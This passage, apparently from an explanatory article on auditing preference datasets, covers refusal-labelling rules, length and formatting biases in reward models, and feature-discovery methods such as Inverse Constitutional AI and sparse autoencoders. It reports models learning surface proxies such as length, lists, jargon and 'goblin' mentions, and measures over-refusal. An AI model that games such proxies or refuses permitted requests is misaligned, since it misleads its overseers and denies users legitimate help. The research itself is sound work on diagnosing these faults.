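| R3 | Sensitive, operational | Refusal | Justified refusal |
| R5 | Sensitive, operational | Substantive | Harmful compliance |
| R6 | Benign topic | Substantive | Helpful compliance |
| R7 | Sensitive, framed, not operational | Substantive | Helpful compliance |
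| R8 | Any | Neither a refusal nor informative | Partial compliance |
| R9 | Self-harm, unless framed and not operational | Refusal that points to help | Justified refusal |

The verdicts, from best to worst, are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The response with the better verdict is chosen. If the verdicts tie, or no rule covers one of the responses, the responses don't form a pair. In one pair, the prompt asks for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers. One response discusses them and the other declines, so R6 beats R1.

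A logic solver confirmed that no response can receive two different verdicts, but this doesn't make the rules complete or sensible. Of the 5,120 possible combinations of attributes, 476 fall under no rule. These include most responses to plain questions about sensitive topics, where the user states no purpose and asks for no method. R5 also treats every substantive answer to an operational request on a sensitive topic as harmful, even when it offers a safe alternative.

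### What the 465 pairs reward

Lyu and Rahmani had Qwen3.5-9B answer 3,020 prompts three times each, with instructions to be direct, to be cautious, or to decline anything that touched a sensitive area. They then selected 481 pairs, using only prompts that gave a pair under both the rules and an LLM judge. Eleven of these were ties and five contained a response that no rule covered, which left 465 pairs from 345 prompts. In 373 of them, helpful compliance was chosen over an unjustified refusal. In 90, a justified refusal was chosen over harmful compliance, and in the other two, partial compliance was chosen over an unjustified refusal.

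Every pair is therefore discordant on refusal. The refusal was rejected in 375 pairs and chosen in 90, so overall the pairs strongly reward compliance, with a McNemar's statistic of about 175. All 375 pairs with benign or framed requests reward answering, and all 90 with operational requests on sensitive topics reward refusing. This perfect split is guaranteed because the same attributes define the prompt types and determine the labels. Testing whether the labels fit the prompts would require a classification of the prompts from another source.

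The prompts' sources provide a rough check on the attributes. Only 73 of the 465 pairs use prompts from collections of harmful prompts, but 90 pairs reward refusal. At least 17 of those 90 must therefore use prompts from collections classed as benign or as prone to over-refusal (safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones). In those pairs, either the attributes or the collection's classification is wrong.

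Lyu and Rahmani also compared Llama's descriptions of 200 prompts with the most common answer from six human raters. The table gives the share of matches and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level of chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Prompt attribute | Matches | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 78.6% | 0.72 |
| Educational or research purpose | 78.5% | 0.48 |
| Historical setting | 96.9% | 0.71 |
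| Fiction | 100% | 1.00 |
| Asks for a method | 93.7% | 0.87 |
| Asks for steps | 76.4% | 0.46 |

The score for topic understates Llama's accuracy, because the raters had only four topics to choose from, and in 30 of the 40 mismatches Llama had picked a topic that wasn't on their list. The perfect score for fiction is based on just 12 fictional prompts. Almost all the errors on the two weakest attributes were false positives. Llama reported an educational purpose in 36 prompts where the raters saw none, and a request for steps in 43 where they saw none, but it missed only one educational purpose and no requests for steps.

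Such an error can reverse a label. Suppose a student asks, for a class, why phishing emails fool people. The request is framed but not operational, so an answer beats a refusal. If Llama wrongly records that the student asked for steps, the refusal counts as justified and the answer as harmful, so the refusal wins. Lyu and Rahmani did not measure how often this happened, nor did they check the response attributes or the final labels against human judgment.

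Llama did not fill in the form at all for eight of the 200 prompts. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, and Llama instead declined and encouraged the user to seek help. This did not happen with any training prompt, but an auditor who uses a safety-trained model as a labeller should check which prompts are missing from the table.

Lyu and Rahmani then trained Gemma-4-12B-it on the 465 pairs with DPO, in five runs with different random seeds. On average, the trained models refused 40.8% of 1,319 benign prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 85.0% of 655 toxic prompts. Lyu and Rahmani don't report refusal rates for the model before training, so readers can't tell how training on the pairs changed its refusals.

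### The same pairs with a judge's labels

The stored verdicts were also used to compare the rules with an LLM judge. The judge was the same Llama model, with one-sentence descriptions of the rules in its instructions. It gave both responses the same verdict in 22 of the 465 pairs. In the other 443, its verdicts led to the same label as the rules 350 times and the opposite label 93 times.

| Verdicts behind the label | Pairs under the rules | Pairs under the judge |
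|---|---|---|
| Helpful compliance beat an unjustified refusal | 357 | 124 |
| Helpful compliance beat a justified refusal | 0 | 295 |
| Helpful compliance beat partial compliance | 0 | 11 |
| A justified refusal beat harmful compliance | 84 | 8 |
| A justified refusal beat partial compliance | 0 | 3 |
| Partial compliance beat an unjustified refusal | 2 | 1 |
| Partial compliance beat harmful compliance | 0 | 1 |

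In two-thirds of the pairs, the judge's labels favour compliance over a refusal that the judge also labelled justified. The way it assigned verdicts suggests inconsistency rather than a tendency to reward answers to dangerous requests. The judge labelled each response in a separate call and interpreted the prompt afresh each time. Under the rules, an answer counts as helpful only if the prompt is acceptable to answer, and a refusal counts as justified only if it is not. The two verdicts cannot both be right for the same prompt, so the judge applied its instructions inconsistently in 295 pairs.

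The rule-based labels can never produce this combination, because one description of the prompt covers both responses. So the zero in that column is not evidence that the descriptions are correct.

Much of the difference between the two columns also has no effect on training, because DPO uses only the choice and not the verdicts behind it. The judge reversed only 93 labels in all, so at least 202 of the 295 pairs had the same chosen response under the judge and the rules. The change that matters is that a refusal won in 11 pairs by the judge's verdicts, compared with 84 under the rules.

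Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma on the 443 pairs five times with each set of labels. On benign prompts, the models trained on judge labels refused 45.6% of the time and those trained on rule-based labels 40.5%, though one would expect from these counts that the judge labels would produce a more compliant model. The gap was between 4.7 and 5.5 percentage points for every seed. On toxic prompts, the rates were 84.8% and 85.0%, too close to tell apart.

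Lyu and Rahmani do not explain the result. Without refusal rates for the untrained model, we can't tell whether the judge labels made refusals more common or only reduced them less. The refusal measure is also crude. It searches the first 400 characters for set phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a helpful answer that opens with "I'm sorry to hear that" counts as a refusal.

### Publishing what decided each pair

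Developers can save auditors work by publishing a dataset's composition. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) do so in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* for 1,220 pairs about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They wanted to reward answers based on the legal passages supplied with the question, and abstention when those passages are not enough.

Four language models responded to 100 questions, with six sets of passages per question. Three sets included the passage needed for the answer, and three left it out. An LLM judge labelled each response separately. When the needed passage was there, an answer beat an abstention. If both responses answered, the one more faithful to the passages won, with ties broken by correctness and then completeness. When the passage was missing, the only criterion was whether a response abstained, and an abstention beat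 an answer.

| What decided the pair | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answering when the needed passage was present | 610 | 50.0% |
| Abstaining when it was missing | 347 | 28.4% |
| Faithfulness to the passages | 169 | 13.9% |
| Correctness | 56 | 4.6% |
| Completeness | 38 | 3.1% |

Nearly four-fifths of the pairs reward a correct decision about whether to answer. Few reward a better answer, and only 56 depended on whether the legal conclusion was right. Anyone planning to use the data to teach legal accuracy could see from this table that most of the pairs don't reward it.

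The labels behind the table seem fairly stable. When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the pairs with labels from other LLM judges, 91.7% kept the same chosen response and 1.2% reversed. But the number of pairs overstates the independent evidence. If three models answer a question and the fourth abstains, that abstention appears in three pairs.

The table also shows only the first difference between the two responses in each pair. A pair decided by faithfulness may also differ in correctness, and training will use both differences. To measure how strongly the dataset rewards correctness, an auditor would have to cross-tabulate the correctness of the chosen and rejected responses across every pair in which both answered.

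Franzone and colleagues found that response length, which is not in the table, closely followed the decision to answer. When the passage was present, the chosen answers averaged 94 tokens and the rejected abstentions 11. When it was missing, the chosen abstentions averaged 12 tokens and the rejected answers 104. In pairs where both responses answered, chosen and rejected responses averaged nearly the same length.

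To even out the lengths, they had a model rewrite the short responses. When a short abstention had been rejected in favor of an answer, the model replaced it with a confident answer made up without the passages. The rewrite therefore changed what the rejected response did as well as its length, and the pair now compared a supported answer with an invented one. Ministral-8B, a small open model, reached 81.8% accuracy on a test set rewritten in the same way after training on the rewritten pairs, compared with 61.9% after training on the originals. The improvement could have come from the more even lengths or from the new contrast. Because edits can change what responses do, the responses need to be counted again after any edit.

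### Wrong labels and missing columns

Random labelling mistakes mostly weaken the result. If the labeller in the invented example mislabelled 5% of responses at random, the mean difference would shrink from 0.10 to about 0.09, and McNemar's statistic would fall from 25 to about 19. Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse, because they can create a preference that isn't there. For example, suppose the chosen replies to upset users often begin with "I'm sorry" as an expression of sympathy. A labeller that detects refusals by searching for that phrase would count these replies as refusals, and the dataset would wrongly appear to reward refusing upset users.

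Reading a sample of pairs from each cell will catch many such errors. An auditor who reads only the surprising cells, such as the 120 pairs in which compliance with a harmful request won, will correct only the errors that made the dataset look bad, and the revised table will make the dataset look better than it should.

Even careful labelling misses properties that nobody thought to count. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset of 5,386 pairs in which an expert wrote 91.0% of the chosen responses and several language models wrote the rejected ones. A table of what the responses did would not show that these pairs also reward sounding like the experts. Lyu and Rahmani's pairs have a similar problem. Responses generated under the instruction to decline anything sensitive were rejected in 346 pairs and chosen in 75, so training also penalizes any habits of style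 that came with that instruction. Such a property is easy to count once someone has thought of it, but separating its effect from that of refusal requires a regression with controls.

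## Which statistics test for a property you already suspect?

An auditor who suspects that a dataset rewards length or formatting can check in several ways, from a single count to an experiment on rewritten responses, and the results often disagree. Some statistics describe the labels, while others describe a reward model trained on them. Only an experiment can show the effect of changing one property while keeping the rest the same.

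### How often the longer response wins

The simplest statistic leaves out pairs of equal length and takes

length share = (pairs whose chosen response is longer) / (pairs whose responses differ in length).

If the labels had nothing to do with length, the longer response would be preferred in about 50% of pairs. The standard error of this share is about 0.5 / √n for n pairs, so in a dataset of 10,000 pairs, a share of 52% is four standard errors from an even split. McNemar's test makes the same comparison for a yes-or-no property.

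A length share of 60% can understate how strongly DPO training favours length. The share counts every pair equally, whether the chosen response is longer by one token or by 500, but pairs with a high DPO loss have more influence on the weights. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) plotted the loss for 1,000 random pairs and found that it was large when the chosen response was longer and small when it was shorter. A likely reason is that the loss adds up log probabilities over every token. When training makes both responses less probable, the longer one's log probability usually falls further, so a pair with a longer chosen response looks wrongly ranked.

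Some developers filter preference pairs by length. For *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), a family of open Japanese models, the developers sampled four responses to each prompt, had another model score them, and paired the best with the worst. They then dropped every pair in which one final answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This filter limits the size of the length difference but not its direction. If the chosen answer were 40% longer in every pair, the dataset would pass with a length share of 100%. The filter also checks only the final answer, while the loss sums over the entire response, including any reasoning before the answer. It is therefore worth recomputing the length share after a filter like this.

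### How much reward came with length

The length share is also the accuracy of a classifier that always picks the longer response. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares this number with the behaviour of trained reward models. Researchers already knew that RLHF made responses longer, but most had dismissed this as a side effect of the reinforcement learning algorithm.

The study used three datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to questions. In Stack, upvotes determined which answer to a technical question was preferred. In RLCD, a model wrote both responses in each pair, with instructions that made the rejected one worse. For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

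The average reward can rise because responses get longer or because they score better at the same length. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and calculated

non-length gain = sum over buckets of (share of responses in the bucket) × (mean reward after − mean reward before).

| Dataset | Length share | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Reward gain left at equal length |
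|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 27% |

Of the three datasets, WebGPT had the length share closest to 50%, yet its reward model relied on length the most. The length share measures how often length agrees with the labels, but what a model learns also depends on how hard the other properties are to detect. The WebGPT reward model beat the length rule by only six percentage points, so it had apparently learned little else. In all three datasets, the reward models had low confidence on most training pairs. Where their confidence was high, they mostly scored the longer response higher, even when the label favoured the shorter one.

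A length share of 50% does not rule out a length bias either. The researchers discarded pairs from RLCD until the length differences were symmetric, and the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

The 2% figure for WebGPT is not very reliable. Training raised the average length from 100 to 230 tokens, so few buckets held many responses from both before and after training. In a second run, which kept the model closer to its starting point, the figure was 15%. On Stack, the responses were already near the length limit before training, so there was little room to gain reward by writing more.

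Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. A simulated judge preferred the resulting models to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for models trained with the real reward models. Training for length must have changed something besides length that the judge favored, because taking the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those responses were longer than the ones from the length-trained models.

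These results come from small models and early datasets, and a later test found a smaller role for length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) measured how much DPO improved the win rates of Tülu 2 models, both in an ordinary comparison and in one matched for length. Matching for length reduced the gain from 4.7 to 3.2 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 8.3 to 7.0 for the 70-billion-parameter model, so most of the improvement remained. However, this study measured a judge's choices, not reward.

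### Classifiers that see only the surface

The length rule extends naturally to a classifier that sees several surface features, such as word count, list items, bold text and stray symbols, but not the meaning of the response. The auditor fits it on some of the pairs and measures its accuracy on the rest. Suppose a surface feature gives away the label in a share q of the pairs, and the classifier guesses in the others. Its accuracy is then

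q + (1 − q) / 2 = (1 + q) / 2.

The chat-template marker described earlier revealed the label in about 30% of the Skywork pairs, so a classifier using only that marker, and guessing on the rest, would have been about 65% accurate. That is high enough to prompt someone to look for the cause.

A high score doesn't prove a fault, because better answers may really be longer or better organized. A fault that affects few pairs can also leave the score low. For example, a feature that reveals the label in 0.7% of pairs raises accuracy only from 50% to 50.35%.

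Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) showed in *From Lists to Emojis* that such a small share can still matter. They took pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every example that contained bold text or a list. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen response used one of these formats and the rejected response was the same text without it. They trained a reward model on the mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs per format, which again differed only in the format. A model with no format bias would pick the formatted response 50% of the time.

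| Added pairs, as a share of the dataset | Picks the bold version | Picks the list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The base dataset had at most about 72,000 pairs, so 0.7% is about 500 pairs or fewer. Across the whole dataset, these pairs give a mean difference of only 0.007. But the two responses in each added pair are otherwise identical, so the model can only use the format to rank them. Because the researchers had removed every other example of the format, no pair had the opposite preference. Ordinary datasets contain some opposing pairs, which should weaken the effect.

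Llama-3-8B-it already used bold text and lists often, and DPO made both more common with every one of these reward models, including the one whose training data contained neither. A model's bias can therefore come from somewhere other than the preference pairs.

### Relevance, accuracy and kappa

A rare but consistent preference is easier to see if the auditor reports how often the two responses differ in a property separately from how often the response with more of it wins. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) provides an open-source toolkit that does this. For each pair, an LLM judge decides which response shows more of a trait, such as verbosity, or answers "both" or "neither". The toolkit then compares these answers with the preference labels.

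- Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one response.
- Accuracy, which the paper calls agreement, is the share of those pairs in which the judge's pick was also the chosen response.
- Cohen's kappa adjusts accuracy for chance. In general it is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. The toolkit shuffles the order of the responses, so p_e is 0.5 and, as the *Feedback Forensics* web app explains, kappa is 2 × (accuracy − 0.5).
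- Strength is kappa × relevance.

Strength is the same quantity as the first section's mean difference, D × (2w − 1), with relevance as D and kappa as 2w − 1. It can therefore make a rare but consistent preference look negligible. If the judge had perfectly labelled the pairs with 0.7% added lists, kappa would be 1 but strength would be only 0.007.

In 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous models, the traits with the highest strength were structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16), followed by factual correctness (0.11). If the judge had found one response more verbose in every pair, a strength of 0.16 would mean that the more verbose response won 58% of the time. Conciseness had a strength of −0.09, not the −0.16 expected if it were the exact opposite of verbosity, which makes sense because a response can be shorter without being more concise.

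Findeis and colleagues also compared different labellers of the same response pairs in the MultiPref dataset. The strength of verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Because the responses were identical, the difference must come from the labels. The researchers suggest that non-experts and AI judges may follow simpler rules than experts do.

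These numbers depend on the LLM judge. A judge that often answers "neither" lowers relevance, and one that mistakes long answers for correct ones makes correctness look more popular than it is. Each trait also has its own comparison, so the strengths for formatting, verbosity and correctness may partly measure the same thing.

### Holding length fixed

Logistic regression can separate traits that overlap. For lists and length, the model is

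P(response 1 wins) = σ( a × (list₁ − list₂) + b × (length₁ − length₂) ),

where list is 1 if a response uses a list and 0 otherwise. The coefficient a describes how much a list helps when the two responses are equally long. To turn it into a win-rate difference, the change in the predicted chance of being chosen, the auditor takes σ(a) − 0.5.

Suppose that in 400 pairs exactly one response uses a list, and that response wins 240 times, or 60%. In 300 of these pairs it is also the longer response, and it wins 210 (70%). In the other 100 it is shorter, and it wins 30 (30%). If the length difference is scored as 1 or −1, the regression has to satisfy

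σ(a + b) = 0.7 and σ(a − b) = 0.3.

The solution is a = 0 and b = 0.85, so the apparent preference for lists was entirely a preference for length. If the response with the list had instead won 75% of the time when longer and 50% when shorter, a and b would both be 0.55. A list would then raise the chance of winning by 13 percentage points at equal length, compared with 19 in the raw counts.

This regression is the linear reward model from the first section, given only these two features and trained until it stops improving.

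The choice of controls can also mislead. Writing a list often makes an answer longer. If people like the extra detail, part of the list's appeal comes through length, and controlling for length removes that part. The coefficient then doesn't measure the full effect of adding a list on how often a response wins. Leaving out a control causes the opposite error. If responses with lists are also more accurate and the model omits accuracy, the coefficient for lists includes some of the effect of accuracy. When two properties nearly always occur together, small changes in the dataset can change both coefficients substantially.

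### Feature imprint

A similar regression can use a reward model's scores in place of the labels. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, call the resulting coefficients the feature imprint. They divide properties into target features, which the designers want to reward, and spoiler features, which a model may learn by accident. GPT-4 Turbo labelled responses in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset for two target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 spoilers, including eloquence and positive sentiment. The regression is

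score of a response = α (one value per prompt) + sum of β × feature + error.

The α term absorbs everything the two responses in a pair share. Each pair contributes two scores, so the regression in effect explains the difference between the scores by the differences between the responses' features. A feature's coefficient therefore depends only on pairs whose responses differ on that feature.

Revel and colleagues compared two versions of an OpenAssistant reward model, one trained without the dataset and one with it. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, meaning that the second model scored a harmless response about two points higher than a harmful one with otherwise identical labels, on a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The comparison matters because a large imprint in the second model alone could have come from its other training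 data.

An imprint describes the model, which can disagree with the labels it was trained on. After training, the OpenAssistant model still ranked 26% of the pairs against the human choice. GPT-4's preference, derived from its helpfulness and harmlessness labels, matched the human choice in only 34% of the pairs that the model ranked against that choice both before and after training, compared with 86% of the pairs where the model agreed with it both times. Many of the human labels may have been wrong, but GPT-4 and the OpenAssistant model may also share a bias. GPT-4 also supplied the features for the regression. It found no difference in the target features in 73% of pairs, so their coefficients depend on roughly the remaining quarter.

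Revel and colleagues handled overlapping features by calculating each one's variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features explain. They removed features with a factor above 5, meaning an R² above 0.8. Removing them makes the remaining coefficients more stable, but if the model still rewards a removed feature, its effect will be attributed to the features correlated with it.

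### Correlates and causes

A property causes a response to be chosen if changing that property alone would change the labeller's decision. It is a correlate if it helps predict the decision, whatever the reason. Suppose labellers always pick the more accurate answer, and accurate answers usually contain lists because the stronger model tends to write them. Accuracy then causes the choice, and the list is only a correlate.

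The labels do not record the labeller's reasons, so a reward model can learn to reward accuracy, lists or a mixture. What it learns depends on how easily it detects each and on whether enough pairs contain an accurate answer without a list. This matters when a language model trains against the reward, because adding a list is much easier than becoming more accurate.

No statistic computed from natural pairs can fully separate causes from correlates. Rewriting a response to change one property comes closer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate one property, and then rewrote the result to remove it again. The researchers compared the two rewrites and set the original aside, so any habits that GPT-4o brought to rewriting would appear on both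 sides. They used 100 prompts per property, and three people judged each pair. Two statistics summarize the results:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the exaggerated version.
- Miscalibration is the share in which the model's preference differs from that of most of the people.

They tested four reward models, all trained on a version of the Skywork data, and three LLM judges. They also counted the same properties in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. The reward models disagreed with people more about jargon, even though structure had the larger imbalance in the training data and so would seem the more urgent problem. Miscalibration was above 50% for jargon but about 15% for structure, where the models' preference mostly matched people's.

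Across the five properties, the exaggerated feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and 0.36 with the reward models' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models amplify small imbalances in their training data. The evidence fits that explanation but does not establish it, because the study did not include a comparison model trained without the Skywork pairs. Some of the bias may have come from the base models, as Zhang and colleagues' results for bold text suggest. Even these pairs do not isolate one property perfectly, since a rewrite that adds jargon may also make an answer harder to follow or less accurate.

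### Testing a reward for one word

OpenAI used a simpler comparison to trace its models' habit of mentioning goblins. According to its account, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" rose by 52%. After GPT-5.4, staff found that the mentions were concentrated in responses to users who had selected the playful "Nerdy" personality. Those responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses.

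OpenAI suspected that a reward signal used in reinforcement learning favored the words "goblin" and "gremlin". There was no preference dataset in which to count them, so OpenAI compared the model's training outputs that contained either word with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

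Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores, much as the α term does in SEAL, but it does not show that the word itself raised the score. Outputs that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the output again would separate the word's effect from that of the other playful language, but OpenAI's account describes no such test. The 76.2% figure also reflects only the direction of the difference, not its size.

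The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. OpenAI then removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

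## How can an audit find properties nobody thought to check?

OpenAI's staff noticed the goblins because the word is odd. A less conspicuous habit could be missed, because someone has to suspect a property before they can measure it with any of the statistics in the previous section. Two kinds of method propose properties as well as test them. In the first, a language model reads individual pairs and suggests why the chosen response was preferred. The second starts from numerical representations of the responses, finds the main ways paired responses differ, and then uses a language model to name each difference.

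### Principles that reproduce the labels

In constitutional AI, a language model labels responses by following a short written list of principles, called a constitution. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) start with the labels instead and search for a constitution of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the labels as possible. Their search has five steps.

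1. A language model reads one labelled pair at a time and proposes short rules that could explain the choice, such as selecting the more polite response. One version of the prompt asks specifically for bad traits, because a single prompt seldom produced both good and bad ones.
2. A clustering algorithm groups rules with similar meanings.
3. The algorithm draws one rule at random from each group.
4. A language model applies every remaining rule to every pair, answering "first", "second" or "not relevant".
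5. The algorithm drops rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs or that don't help to predict the labels. It ranks the rest by correct answers minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few, usually five.

Divided by the number of pairs, the ranking score in the last step is the strength statistic from the previous section.

To test a constitution, Findeis and colleagues gave it to a language model and compared the model's choices with the original labels. The default model in the table chose which response was better without a constitution. The first three rows use GPT-3.5-Turbo and 30 synthetic pairs, with no separate test set. The last two use GPT-4o and human-labelled pairs from AlpacaEval, 65 to find the principles and another 65 to test them.

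| Labels to reproduce | Default model | Model with the constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite responses win | 100% | 92.2% |
| The same labels, flipped | 0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | 26.9% | 66.4% |

On the real AlpacaEval labels, the constitution made agreement slightly worse. GPT-4o's default preferences already match most of these annotators' tastes, so it can reproduce their labels whether or not the principles are right. The flipped labels are a harder test, but a model could do well on them just by picking the response it would normally reject. Reversing the default model's choices gave 72.3% agreement, which is higher than with the constitution. The clearest evidence that the method recovers particular preferences therefore comes from the arbitrary tastes, where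 the model has no strong preference of its own. The testing and filtering steps are important, since agreement on the arbitrary tastes fell to 51.7% when principles were drawn at random from the clusters instead.

In a larger search, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs and tested the ones that looked like biases on about 13,000 pairs. A rule favouring the overly long response matched 57% of the choices in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM. The model treated this rule as relevant to 97% of pairs in both datasets, so it probably picked the longer response whether or not that response was too long. A rule favouring neutrality over information matched 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM but 41% in Chatbot Arena.

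Very different constitutions can reproduce the same labels equally well, so annotators may not have used a principle that succeeds. Findeis and colleagues also warn that a constitution without harmful principles shouldn't be taken as evidence that the dataset has no harmful biases. The 10% cutoff alone would remove the rule about lists in the earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, even though 0.7% of pairs were enough to create a strong bias there.

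### Finding the differences before naming them

*What's In My Human Feedback?*, by Movva and colleagues, leaves the labels out until the last step. The method starts with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. An OpenAI model turns each response into 1,536 numbers, and subtracting one list from the other gives

e_diff = e(response A) − e(response B).

Whatever the two responses share, such as their general subject, mostly cancels out in e_diff, but a reader still can't interpret the numbers that remain. A sparse autoencoder converts them into 32 features, of which about four are nonzero for a typical pair. It is trained to rebuild e_diff accurately from those few, so the features come to represent the differences that recur most across the dataset. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of the property and negative when response B does. Because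 this step uses no labels, it shows which preferences the dataset can measure, and developers can run it before paying anyone to label the pairs.

GPT-5 then names each feature. It reads five pairs with large values and writes a short description of what sets response A apart, such as "uses emojis", and repeats this five times with different examples. To test a name, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs in which the feature is nonzero and picks the response that fits the name better, or neither. The correlation between these answers and the feature's values is the name's fidelity. Movva and colleagues keep the best of the five names and discard the feature if the correlation could easily be due to chance.

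On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with only 4.9 when the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarizing data in fewer dimensions. The test is fairly easy to pass, though. With 300 pairs and 32 features to test, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, and a name with that correlation accounts for only 3% of the variation in its feature. The mean correlation was 0.33. Even a perfect name would score below 1, because the judge gives only three possible answers while the feature varies continuously. Still, an auditor should read some pairs before relying on a name.

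The last step uses the labels to fit the previous section's logistic regression, with one named feature at a time in place of lists and with length as the control. From a version that uses only the feature's sign, Movva and colleagues calculate how much A's predicted chance of winning changes when A rather than B has the property, with length held fixed. This win-rate difference is about twice as large as the previous section's σ(a) − 0.5, which measures the change from an even chance. A difference of −31 points means that the response with the property wins about 34.5% of the time.

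### How much of the preference the features capture

If the 32 features miss most of what determines the labels, the audit may miss the most important properties too. Movva and colleagues checked this by predicting the labels from the features alone and comparing these predictions with those of a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a random pair in which response A won gets a higher predicted score for A than a random pair in which response B won. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

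| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding difference | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Mean | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

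LMArena is a later name for Chatbot Arena, and HH-RLHF is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Community Alignment comes from the *Cultivating Pluralism* study described earlier. The features capture nearly everything the reward model learned from LMArena but less than a third of what it learned from HH-RLHF. Much of the shortfall on HH-RLHF arises before the autoencoder, since the full embedding difference also performs poorly on that dataset. This may be partly because the embeddings cover only the responses. Adding terms for how each response relates to its prompt raised the embeddings' AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674.

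Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they chose a response. In 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, an LLM judge found that the explanation matched at least one of the pair's four most active features. For four inactive features picked at random, the rate was 33.3%. The judge was told to ignore direction, so if an annotator liked a response for discussing AI, that explanation would match a feature for avoiding the subject. The result shows that the features often concern what annotators cared about, but not whether they get the direction of the preference right.

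Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, taking the ten strongest properties from each method on each of five datasets. After controlling for length and the other properties from the same method, 43 of their 50 properties predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce general principles, such as answering with specifics, and on LMArena it missed both the preference for Markdown formatting and the dislike of refusals. But 21 of its properties still helped predict the labels when one regression included the properties from both methods, so using both would find more than using either alone.

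### What the seven datasets reward

The table shows selected results from the full study, which covers seven datasets. The last column is the share of pairs in which the feature is active.

| Dataset | Property of the response | Win-rate difference (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 | 45% |
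| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfills a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 | 10% |
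| Tülu 3 | Is short and minimal | −34 | 42% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough version of the mean difference from the first section, D × (2w − 1). For LMArena, this is about −0.05 for refusals and 0.09 for formatting. The preference against refusals is more consistent than the preference for formatting, but the first step of training would reinforce formatting more strongly than it would discourage refusals.

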